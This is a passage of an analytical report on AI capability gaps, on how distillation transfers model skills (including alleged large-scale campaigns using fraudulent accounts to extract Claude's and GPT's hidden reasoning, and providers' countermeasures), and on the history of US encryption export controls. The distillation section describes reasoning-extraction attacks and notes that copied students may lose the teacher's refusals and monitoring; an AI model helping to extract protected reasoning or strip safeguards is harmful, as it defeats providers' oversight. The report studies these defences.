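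Epoch's estimate makes this testable. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, closed models on that trend would have reached its level in November 2026, and open models six to seven months behind would get there in May or June 2027. An open model that matches Mythos Preview's April score on the same cyber index well before then will have caught up faster than the old trend implied. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is an early candidate because the company's first results suggested it might be better than GLM-5.3 at building exploits.

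To measure reliably whether the gap is widening or narrowing, testers would have to give each new open and closed model the same private tests and token budget, include restricted closed models, and report the levels that no open model has reached. They should also train each open model further before testing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. In biology, the most useful addition would be a trial in a real laboratory comparing novices who use the best open model with novices who use the best closed one.

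## How much capability distillation passes on and whether it can be stopped

Distillation, in which a student model learns from a stronger teacher's outputs, is one reason cheap and open-weight models can follow a flagship within months. It can make a small student much more capable than its own training compute would normally allow. But the student still needs a capable starting point, and it mostly learns the skills that the teacher's outputs cover. Companies can make unauthorised copying slower and more expensive but probably can't end it, and access controls don't affect a company that distils its own flagship.

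### Matching the teacher's probabilities

At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. In the oldest form of distillation, the developer adjusts the student until its probabilities, q, are close to the teacher's, p. Training reduces this loss, summed over all possible next tokens x:

loss = Σ p(x) × ln(p(x) / q(x))

The loss is zero when the two models agree exactly. Suppose only three tokens are possible. The teacher gives them 70%, 20% and 10%, and the student gives them 50%, 25% and 25%. The loss is then

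0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.25) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.25) ≈ 0.10

Training raises the student's probability for the first token and lowers the other two, the third most of all.

Ordinary text contains much less information, because it shows only the one token the author wrote. A student would need about 100 examples of the same context to estimate the 70% to within five percentage points, and most contexts occur only once. The teacher learned those probabilities in its own, much larger training run, so the student can learn from them without repeating that run.

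DistilBERT, distilled from Google's BERT in 2019, was an early success. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took 3% of the compute used to train BERT.

This method requires the teacher's weights or an interface that returns its full probabilities, which commercial providers generally don't offer. So it is mainly useful to a company distilling its own model, or to anyone using an open-weight teacher.

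### Training on the teacher's answers

The other main form of distillation needs only ordinary access to the teacher. The developer sends the teacher many questions, collects its written answers and filters out the bad ones, for example by running any code they contain. The student then learns to predict the remaining answers token by token, as it would any other text. The developer can also use the teacher to write practice tasks or grade the student's work during reinforcement learning.

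A teacher model's correct answers are especially valuable on hard problems, which a small model rarely solves by itself. Suppose a model with 20 billion parameters solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, and each try takes 10,000 tokens. It would need about 4 × 10^17 operations to find one solution to learn from. A teacher with 500 billion parameters that succeeds 70% of the time would need about 1.4 × 10^16, or 28 times less, even though each of its tries takes more computation.

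In an early study from 2023, researchers at Berkeley trained small models on ChatGPT's answers, and human raters often judged their answers about as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving, the small models closed little of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training examples covered well. They had mostly copied ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style. The researchers concluded that using a better base model would help more than training on more of ChatGPT's answers.

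DeepSeek got much better results in January 2025 by including the teacher's reasoning. It used DeepSeek-R1 to help produce about 800,000 examples, roughly three-quarters of them reasoning problems, and trained six existing open-weight models on these examples. The table shows how five of the models scored on a competition mathematics exam (AIME 2024) and a set of difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond).

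| Model | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Student, 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student, 70 billion | 70.0% | 65.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% |

DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter base model with large-scale reinforcement learning and no teacher. That model scored 47.0% in mathematics, about 26 points below the distilled model of the same size.

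The distillation took far less compute than pretraining. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek trained on them twice, the 32-billion-parameter student needed about 1.5 × 10^21 operations. Alibaba had used roughly 3.5 × 10^24 to pretrain the model it started from, over 2,000 times as much. A company that can download a good base model can therefore add a great deal of reasoning ability with very little compute, but someone has to pretrain the base model first.

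### What limits the student

DeepSeek's results show that size matters, since the smallest student model learned much less than the others from the same training data. The starting model matters too. The 70-billion-parameter student, built on Meta's Llama, did slightly worse in mathematics than the 32-billion-parameter one, built on Alibaba's Qwen.

A stronger teacher usually helps, but a student can do worse if its teacher is too far ahead of it. Dan Busbridge and colleagues at Apple found this in 2025 when they measured how a student's error depends on its size, the number of training tokens and the teacher's own error. They also found that ordinary training matches distillation if the student has enough compute and data. Distillation saves compute if the teacher already exists or will train several students, but not if a developer has to build a teacher for a single student. These experiments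 covered probability matching during pretraining, so they are only a rough guide to copying a reasoning model's answers.

How much of a teacher model's ability a student model acquires depends on what the copier can collect. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists the number of teacher outputs and the compute available for training among the factors that determine a student's abilities. The kind of output also matters. Providers now usually show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, and two companies have tested how much this withholds.

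Anthropic found that a student model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8% (许超, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, 2026). *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes a similar OpenAI experiment, in which an Astra-class teacher did programming and defensive security work. One copy of the student learned from the teacher's full reasoning and another from summaries, and both then had a little reinforcement learning. The scores below are for the largest token budget, about 520,000 tokens.

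| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6% | 38.4% |

Full reasoning helped on both tests, but reinforcement learning helped more. Before reinforcement learning, the student trained on full reasoning scored 12 points higher on SEC-bench Pro than the student trained on summaries. Reinforcement learning then raised the summary-trained student's score by 29 points. A rival that can get only summaries can therefore make up much of the difference if it is good at reinforcement learning. With a budget of about 16,000 tokens, the summary-trained student scored 18.0% on ExploitBench and the student trained on full reasoning scored 13.6%, perhaps because the latter had learned to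 reason at greater length than the budget allowed.

OpenAI concluded that a student model trained on large amounts of a teacher model's full reasoning from permitted tasks can learn skills beyond those tasks, so the teacher's refusals don't reliably keep dangerous skills out of the student. The student won't necessarily learn to refuse the same requests, and its developer may not add its own monitoring.

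### What Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government reported

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of secretly collecting Claude's outputs to train their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

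Anthropic attributed the campaigns with "high confidence" based on IP addresses, account data and infrastructure, and other companies corroborated some of the attributions. The requests focused on reasoning, coding and tool use. DeepSeek also allegedly had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

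Anthropic added Alibaba in June. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, an American think tank focused on technological competition, gives the later figures and stresses that nobody has independently verified Anthropic's counts. DeepSeek's own 800,000 examples help interpret these numbers.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Multiple of DeepSeek's 800,000 examples |
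|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 0.2 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 4 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 16 |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | 36 |

The last three totals are large enough to matter, although an exchange isn't always a complete example. A long programming task can take a hundred exchanges, and at that rate MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would cover only 130,000 tasks.

In September, the US National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI named those four companies, along with StepFun and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and say the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They say Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable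 5 to train Kimi K3, and that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. Anthropic separately says in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that Z.ai distilled leading American models' hacking abilities.

OpenAI followed on 30 September with *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, an account of a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The activity began in early July and involved 15,000 suspicious users before OpenAI stopped it on 28 July. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" to people working for Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company published no evidence for this. OpenAI told him it was withholding further details for security reasons.

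The accused companies have said little in public about how they trained their models. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, but his article included no reply. Alibaba has denied a related allegation about chip supply, according to SCSP. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that the Chinese government warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI.

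### How much of the rivals' progress it explains

Sceptics can accept that the copying happened and still doubt that it explains much. Lichtenberg (2026) placed Anthropic's accusation within a long-running dispute over what counts as fraud and what is standard practice. Developers everywhere train on text written by other models, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes that some prominent early research on reasoning built on Google's Gemini.

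The agencies' list blurs that distinction. It includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use, among the models that Moonshot allegedly distilled. The agencies also list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled for R1 and V3, but both came out months after R1 and could have contributed only to later versions.

Timing also limits what Moonshot could have gained from Fable 5, which came out less than seven weeks before Kimi K3's weights were due. That is enough time to improve the last stages of training but not to build a model from scratch. The volume of data also suggests that distillation adds to pretraining rather than replacing it. If MiniMax's 13 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens of output, they came to 26 billion tokens, under 0.2% of a 15-trillion-token pretraining run.

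Late-stage training can still make a large difference, as it did for DeepSeek's student models. At GPT-6 Astra's launch price of $50 per million tokens, 26 billion tokens would cost $1.3 million, which is very little for data that could save months of reinforcement learning.

Past scores don't settle how much capability distillation passes on. SCSP estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Epoch's index shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November. The gap was smallest before most of the distillation that the agencies describe. It might have grown further without distillation, and SCSP points out that benchmarks can't separate the effect of distillation from that of Chinese companies' own engineering.

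Anthropic also has an interest in the answer. It supports chip export controls and argues that distillation makes them look less effective than they are, because it gives Chinese developers another way to catch up. This could be true, but it would also suit Anthropic if rivals' progress came mostly from copying Claude. The evidence so far supports the moderate view that distillation speeds up the last part of training for companies that can already build strong base models.

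### Countermeasures and their costs

Providers have concentrated on protecting hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published three days after the release of GPT-6.2, reported tests of the model's new protections. Attempts to extract the reasoning behind earlier answers succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra's original protections and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra's. For the reasoning behind the current answer, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. The tests used six attacking models that adapted their attempts as they went, but future attackers may find methods that OpenAI didn't test.

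O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects to providers hiding a model's reasoning because customers pay for those tokens and need them to trace errors. The first sign that an AI agent is going wrong often appears in its reasoning, so without it a bad process may run for longer before anyone notices.

The new protections also make some applications more expensive. If a developer shortens or edits earlier parts of a conversation, GPT-6.2 discards the reasoning that came after the change. The model then has to reason again, which takes more time and tokens and can make the answer worse. OpenAI recommends that developers only add to the history, or shorten it with OpenAI's tool.

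Anthropic uses classifiers to detect extraction attempts and says that fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests trigger them. Even at that rate, the classifiers can block more legitimate requests than extraction attempts. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an extraction attempt and the classifiers catch 90% of them. With an error rate of 0.1%, they would block 90 extraction attempts and about 1,000 legitimate requests in every million. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive, so some legitimate customers are charged for requests that go unanswered. OpenAI gives no comparable error rate in its account.

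Usage limits on individual accounts do little against a large network of them. Alibaba's alleged campaign used almost 25,000 accounts over 45 days, averaging about 26 exchanges per account per day. Many programmers use a model more than that, so a limit low enough to stop the campaign would also restrict them. Providers instead look for accounts that behave alike. OpenAI closes thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and Anthropic has closed some within two hours of their first attempt. Anthropic also made verification stricter for educational accounts, security researchers and startups, because copiers had often exploited those routes.

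The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, so that the data is less useful to them. The agencies also say that copiers already check the quality of the answers they collect. A legitimate user wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers without knowing why. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it announced silent limits on a related activity, using Claude to develop competing models, and estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026) believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced hidden interventions of that kind. Anthropic's measures against distillation itself were visible to users.

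OpenAI tightened its terms of use on 20 November. Customers may not use its models to write training data, grade answers or select data for a competing model, even on someone else's behalf. Companies that resell direct access need approval first. These terms give OpenAI clear grounds for closing an account but are less useful against a foreign company that buys its data from a third party, which Martindale describes as hard to stop. OpenAI also wants Congress to let the government identify and sanction foreign companies that extract capabilities.

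Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that its defences have cut the reasoning tokens that copiers collect by 90 to 99%. If the same cut applied to the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February, between 160,000 and 1.6 million would remain. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples fall within that range, so the defences might prevent useful distillation if the cut is close to 99%, but only make it harder if the cut is close to 90%.

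The defences also cost Anthropic revenue, because copiers are paying customers. It says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. A provider with less to lose from copying has little reason to give up that revenue, and copiers can move to whichever strong model has the weakest protection. Anthropic has therefore urged other developers to adopt similar defences.

### Distillation within one company

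None of these measures applies when a company distils its own flagship. It has the weights, so it can use the flagship's full output probabilities and complete reasoning. It can also generate as much data as its chips allow, without refusals or account limits. Anthropic says leading developers routinely make smaller, cheaper models this way, and Epoch AI reports that Meta trained its smaller Llama 4 models using a larger one, Behemoth.

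OpenAI hasn't said whether it made Luna or GPT-6.2 Sol by distillation. Distillation would help explain how GPT-6.2 Sol reached the Critical tier so soon after GPT-6 Astra, but better training methods or a larger training run than its price suggests could also explain it.

A company that distills its own flagship model poses a different risk from a rival that copies it, because the company can give the student model the flagship's safeguards as well as its skills. It can train the student to refuse the same requests and keep it on its own servers behind the same monitors. The risk depends mainly on whether the company tests the student as carefully as the flagship, which most current laws don't require for a student below their compute thresholds.

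The distinction disappears if the company publishes the student's weights, because anyone can then use the student as a teacher with full access to its probabilities. Account checks can't prevent this.

### Measuring how much of the lag distillation removes

An experiment could separate the effect of distillation from that of a developer's other work. Researchers would take a strong base model trained on text from before chatbots became common, since later web pages contain many answers from closed models, and train several copies of it with the same compute. One copy would learn only from human data and its own reinforcement learning. The others would also get 100,000, 1 million or 10 million answers from a closed model, some with full reasoning and some with summaries of the reasoning.

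Private tests would then show how many points each amount of data added. The researchers would convert points into months by dividing by the pace of the best closed models, which gained roughly 2.2 points a month on Epoch's index between April and November 2026. If distillation added 4 points, that would equal just under two months of progress. Open models trail closed ones by about four months in general ability, so in that case the lag without distillation would be closer to six. The researchers should measure hacking separately, because the gain there could be quite different.

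OpenAI's experiment comes close to this, but it compares two distilled students. Adding a third student, trained with the same compute but without a teacher, would show how much distillation contributed in total.

The new defences also offer a way to test whether copying through interfaces has been important. If it has, open models that begin their late training after October 2026 should fall further behind closed models, especially in the reasoning and coding skills that copiers targeted. A chip shortage or a jump by the closed models could also widen the gap, so the best evidence would come from comparing developers that lost access to closed models' reasoning with those that never relied on it.

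## What happened to export controls on cryptography

The United States has tried before to control the spread of software with a numerical threshold. In the 1990s, the length of an encryption product's keys largely determined how easily an American company could sell it abroad. The government eased exports of 40-bit encryption in 1992, and in 1996 it offered to do the same for 56-bit encryption in return for companies' help with reading users' messages. In January 2000 it stopped using key length as a major test for exports.

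Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, so a key of n bits has 2^n possible values. An attacker who knows no shortcut has to try the keys one by one, and on average finds the right one halfway through. At r keys per second, the search takes

2^(n−1) / r

seconds. Each added bit doubles the work. A 56-bit key has 16 more bits than a 40-bit key, so it takes 2^16, or 65,536, times as long to break.

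*Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) reports that encrypting with a 128-bit key takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit one. A limit on key length therefore made products weaker without noticeably reducing the computing they needed.

Public-key cryptography lets two strangers agree on a secret key over an open line. Attackers know shortcuts against it, so its keys must be at least ten times as long as the message key to give the same protection. The export rules therefore had a second limit on key length, usually 512 bits, for the public-key system that delivered the message key.

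### The 40-bit allowance

After the Second World War, almost nobody outside armies, embassies and intelligence agencies used cryptography, and the United States classed it as a munition. An exporter needed a State Department licence that named the customer, which could take weeks or months to get. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised on these decisions. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) points out that officials could refuse a licence even if the buyer could easily get similar equipment elsewhere.

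In the 1970s, civilians began to develop their own strong cryptography. IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher with a 56-bit key that the government adopted in 1977, and academics invented public-key cryptography. The NSA hoped for legal limits on research, but the committee set up to study the question proposed only that researchers voluntarily show the NSA their papers. The government made no serious attempt after that to restrict the use of cryptography inside the United States, which left it with export controls.

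In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department reached a deal with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of cryptographic software. The deal let companies export mass-market programs after a quick review if the programs used RSA's RC2 or RC4 cipher with keys of no more than 40 bits. The State Department published the detailed conditions in a newsletter, so it could change them without asking for public comment.

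The most thorough contemporary study of the controls is the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), which Congress had requested. Its committee of 16 experts, 13 with security clearances, found no specific analytical basis for the 40-bit limit on key length and thought it was most likely a political compromise. Products for bank transactions could use keys of any length because the government wanted to protect the financial system.

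The limit applied only to exports, but it also weakened products used in the United States. American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad, and a company that kept two versions of a program had to market and support both. Netscape offered a stronger version of its web browser in American shops, but most Americans used the weaker one because they could download it. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. American customers could replace the module, but the committee expected that many would not.

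### Longer keys in exchange for access

The government also looked for a way to permit strong encryption and still read the messages. In early 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which used an 80-bit key. Under an arrangement called key escrow, federal agencies would hold a copy of each chip's key, split into parts, and investigators with legal authority could obtain the parts. The government adopted Clipper as a standard for its own use in 1994, but few others bought it.

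Officials then tied key escrow to exports. In August 1995 they proposed easing export controls on software with keys of up to 64 bits if an approved party held the keys. The Bureau of Export Administration made a broader offer in *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), which also moved most civilian encryption from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. For two years from 1 January 1997, companies could export 56-bit products without key escrow if they committed to developing or selling products with "key recovery", the new name for government access. The Bureau would renew this permission every six months if the company met the milestones in its plan.

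The transfer to Commerce changed less than it might seem. Commerce normally had to consider whether foreign companies already sold a similar product, but President Clinton exempted encryption from that requirement. He also determined that court review of foreign supply would expose classified information. The Justice Department gained a role in reviewing licences. Diffie and Landau report that the State Department's licensing staff moved to Commerce along with the work.

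In September 1998, before the 56-bit offer's planned two years were up, the government announced that it would ease exports of 56-bit products and no longer require a promise of key recovery. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* reports that the 1998 changes also eased exports of stronger products to foreign subsidiaries of American companies, insurers and some other customers.

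### The end of the limit

The government next tried to get other countries to adopt a common limit. It worked through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that had replaced the Western allies' Cold War system for coordinating export controls. In December 1998 its members agreed not to control mass-market encryption with keys of up to 64 bits, which implied that they would control longer keys. But each country decided how to apply the controls, and some, such as Denmark, had never restricted cryptography.

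European support for the controls soon weakened. A 1999 report to the European Parliament described Echelon, an American-led interception network, and many Europeans concluded that the United States was using it to spy on their companies. Diffie and Landau think this turned European governments towards stronger encryption.

On 16 September 1999, Vice President Al Gore announced that the United States would stop using key length as a major test for encryption exports. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), which took effect on 14 January 2000, allowed companies to sell encryption of any key length to private customers in most countries after a technical review. Companies could also sell foreign governments "retail" products, which were widely available and needed little support.

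The European Union ended most controls among its members and close partners in June 2000. The United States matched it in July by dropping licence requirements for those countries, and the Bureau of Export Administration put the change into a final rule in October.

| Date | What American companies could export with relatively little difficulty | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Mass-market software with 40-bit keys | RC2 or RC4, and at most 512 bits for public-key exchange |
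| January 1997 | 56-bit products | A plan to develop or sell key-recovery products |
| September 1998 (announced) | 56-bit products | No promise of key recovery |
| January 2000 | Any key length, to private customers | One technical review |
| July 2000 (announced) | Any key length, to any customer in the EU and partner countries | A technical review, without waiting for its result |

### How quickly people could break the keys

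RSA Data Security and private cryptographers held public contests to show how weak the permitted keys were. The table lists the main results, using figures from the National Research Council, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, an American civil liberties group) and Clayton's *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys*.

| Date | Key | Equipment | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1995 | 40-bit | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers in France | 8 days |
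| January 1996 | 40-bit | One graphics computer costing $83,000 | 8 days |
| January 1997 | 40-bit | About 250 idle university machines | Under 3.5 hours |
| 1997 | 56-bit DES | Up to 14,000 machines in a day | About 90 days |
| February 1998 | 56-bit DES | Volunteers' computers across the internet | 39 days |
| July 1998 | 56-bit DES | EFF's purpose-built machine | 56 hours |
| January 1999 | 56-bit DES | The EFF machine and nearly 100,000 PCs | 22 hours 15 minutes |

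Ian Goldberg, a Berkeley graduate student, broke the 40-bit key in January 1997 on the day RSA opened its contest. His announcement, *Last nail for US crypto export policy?* (Goldberg, 1997), gives his speed as 100 billion keys an hour, enough to try every 40-bit key in 11 hours. The same machines would have taken about 41 years on average to find a 56-bit key, so the 56-bit limit in the government's new offer still gave substantial protection against a student with spare computers.

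DES gave much less protection against someone willing to build special hardware. EFF spent less than $250,000 and less than a year building a machine of custom chips controlled by an ordinary PC. The machine tested 88 billion DES keys a second and won the July 1998 contest in 56 hours. By luck, it found the key after searching a quarter of the possibilities, but an average search would still have taken only 4.7 days. Searching every 40-bit key at that speed would take about 12 seconds.

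Cryptographers had known for years that such a machine was possible. In 1977, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a design for a $20 million machine that would find one DES key a day, and in 1993 Michael Wiener described a $1 million machine that would find one in 3.5 hours. But nobody had publicly built one, and EFF wanted to answer officials who said that breaking a single DES message would take months on computer networks costing millions of dollars. Six months later, EFF's machine and volunteers' computers together reached 245 billion keys a second, according to EFF (1999).

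### The experts' forecast

Blaze and his colleagues had predicted much of this in January 1996. They worked out how long attackers with different budgets would need to find a key, assuming each attacker ran the equipment continuously for three years. A hacker with a $400 card of reprogrammable chips could find a 40-bit key in five hours on average, at a cost of eight cents, but would need 38 years to find a DES key with the same card.

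By one estimate, an attacker with $300,000 could find a DES key in 19 days using reprogrammable chips or in three hours using custom ones. EFF's machine took 4.7 days, so the estimate for custom chips was too optimistic for a first machine. But the forecast was right that a fairly small organisation could afford to break DES, which was what mattered for policy.

Blaze and colleagues also calculated how long a key would stay safe. They assumed that the computing power available for a given price doubled every 18 months. A key must then gain one bit every 18 months to stay equally hard to break:

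bits needed after t years = bits needed now + t / 1.5

The 1996 paper "Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security" recommended keys of at least 75 bits for protection against the best-funded attackers of the time, and at least 90 bits for new systems whose secrets had to last 20 years. The longer keys allowed for expected growth in computing power, which would offset about 14 bits of key length over 20 years. In the next four years, the US government offered no limit close to either figure for products without key recovery.

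A few months later, the National Research Council committee used the same rate of progress but made a more cautious recommendation. It wanted the government to allow easy export of 56-bit DES immediately and raise the limit periodically as technology improved. It expected DES to be "good enough" for most purposes for another decade because only very well-funded and determined organisations could attack it, but a nonprofit did so two years later. The committee had good reasons for choosing DES, since experts had examined it for 20 years without finding a serious shortcut, but it underestimated how soon an attack would become cheap.

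Cheaper computing only partly explains why the limit disappeared. Keys needed about one more bit every 18 months to stay equally hard to break, so a 40-bit key from 1992 needed only about five more by 2000. Raising the limit to 56 bits should have offset 24 years of progress. But 40 bits was already too weak for many uses when officials chose it, and by 1998 customers around the world wanted 128 bits. Since longer keys needed almost no extra computation, buyers had no reason to accept a product that was only just strong enough.

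### Foreign products

American companies argued that the controls mainly sent business to their foreign competitors. The best-known evidence was a George Washington University survey. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 used ciphers stronger than DES. The survey also found 512 foreign companies that made or distributed encryption products.

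Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and American products to be of comparable quality on average. They also described companies that advertised their freedom from American rules. One example, which they took from a government advisory committee, was Brokat, a German company that grew from almost nothing to 250 employees in four years by offering banks stronger encryption than American browsers provided. Brokat had half the European internet banking market, but encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue. Export controls on encryption could therefore also cost American companies much larger sales of other products.

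But a count of products doesn't show how many people used them. The researchers found most of the new products through web searches, and Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work. A National Research Council committee had examined an earlier version of the survey, whose compilers had obtained fewer than a tenth of the products they listed. The committee found serious weaknesses in some products just by reading brochures and manuals. One British product allowed a password of a single character, and a Danish one restricted the characters in its DES key so much that many users' keys would have been weaker than 40 bits.

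The committee also found that very few foreign companies built encryption into general software such as word processors or browsers. A joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA in January 1996 had found no such foreign products. Someone determined to encrypt could get a foreign encryption program, but most people used whatever came with their American software. Both sides could therefore cite the market as evidence.

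### Printed code and the courts

In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program with keys much longer than the export rules allowed. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year, but the government dropped the case without explanation.

Meanwhile MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read easily. The US government didn't challenge the book, probably because the First Amendment protects publishing. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed copy of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

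The Commerce Department kept this distinction in its 1996 rule. Anyone could export source code on paper, but exporting the same code on a disk required permission. The department argued that it controlled software for what it could do on a computer, not for the ideas it contained. It reserved the option to restrict printed code that machines could scan. In 1998, EFF published the design of its DES machine only on paper, because putting the code online might have been a crime.

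Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley graduate student, challenged the rules in court because he wanted to publish a new cipher electronically. A federal district court ruled in 1996 that source code was protected speech, and an appeals court decided in his favor in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel of judges could hear the case. Before they did, the government issued the new export rules and asked the courts to treat the dispute as moot.

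Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case because he wanted to put encryption programs on his course's website. He lost in the district court in 1998. In April 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it sent the case back for the lower court to consider the new rules. Neither case produced a final ruling that the export controls were unconstitutional. The government had changed the rules before the Supreme Court could decide, and Diffie and Landau think it was relieved to avoid the risk of such a ruling.

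Open-source software made enforcement even harder. Loose groups of programmers around the world could write and improve a program together, so there was often no single manufacturer to license. If an American operating system was exported without encryption, foreign programmers could add it. The Bureau accepted this in its January 2000 rule, which let people post most free encryption source code without a review if they sent the Bureau the web address or a copy.

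### Pressure from business and Congress

The internet turned encryption from a specialist product into something that shops, banks and software companies needed. By 1996 members of Congress were introducing bills to loosen the controls. One of them, the SAFE bill, had passed all five House committees that had to consider it when the White House announced its change of policy in 1999. By changing the rules itself, the administration kept the power to change them again. Gore was also running for president and wanted support from Silicon Valley.

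Diffie and Landau give a less obvious reason why the government's resistance weakened. Officials had increasingly defended the controls as a way to catch terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles. Their key-recovery plans therefore suited the police, who investigate particular people with court orders, better than intelligence agencies, which want to search large amounts of foreign traffic undetected. As the plans moved away from the agencies' needs, the agencies supported them less vocally.

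The armed forces also wanted to save money by buying commercial products. If export rules kept strong encryption out of those products, the government would have to keep paying for its own versions. Export restrictions were therefore beginning to conflict with the government's security needs as well as with business interests.

### Whether the delay was a success

Even if the controls could not last, their defenders could count several years of mostly unencrypted traffic as a success. Senior intelligence officials told the National Research Council that interception would become harder in the long run whatever they did. They wanted the controls to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let them learn about each new product when its maker applied for a licence.

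There is good evidence that export controls delayed the use of strong encryption to some extent. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, the controls kept strong encryption out of many of their products, and foreign companies had not filled the gap. The committee concluded from this that the controls had a "nontrivial impact" on the use of cryptography worldwide. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, say that the policy succeeded for 40 of its 50 years.

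It is much harder to say how many years of delay the controls added. The committee noted that few Americans used encryption either, although no law limited what they could use, and suspected that lack of interest explained part of the low use abroad. The American market is an imperfect comparison because the controls also weakened products sold there. But encryption also spread slowly after the controls ended. Firefox users loaded only about half of web pages over encrypted connections in early 2017, so cost, effort and indifference must also have held it back.

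The controls probably had less effect on the targets that mattered most to intelligence agencies. Major powers designed their own ciphers. The committee thought that hostile states were among the least likely to respect a licence, since they could copy American software. Ordinary users and companies were easier to influence because they relied on whatever encryption their software supplier had built in. The NSA may have gained a great deal from their unencrypted traffic, but outsiders can't measure that gain without classified records.

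Diffie and Landau argue that an interception agency has a fraction of a second to decide whether to record a message, so widespread use of even weak, 40-bit encryption would have interfered with that choice. Blaze and colleagues estimated that an agency with $300 million of custom chips could find a 40-bit key in 0.0002 seconds, or about 5,000 keys a second, which is fast enough to read many chosen messages but not to search all the world's traffic. Much of the benefit of the controls may therefore have come from people who used no encryption at all, rather than 40-bit keys.

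The harm from the controls is also hard to add up. It includes foreign sales that American companies lost and thefts that stronger encryption would have prevented. The National Research Council concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm, but it recommended keeping some controls to "buy time" for intelligence agencies to adjust. Its members had access to secret evidence but did not think it changed the main argument.

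### Weak settings that outlived the rules

Software makers had added weak "export-grade" settings to the protocols that protect web connections so they could sell one product everywhere. A browser and a server would agree on the strongest setting they both supported, so two modern programs should never have chosen a weak one. When the rules changed in 2000, many makers kept the export-grade settings so their software would still work with older programs. In 2015 and 2016, researchers found three ways to exploit those settings.

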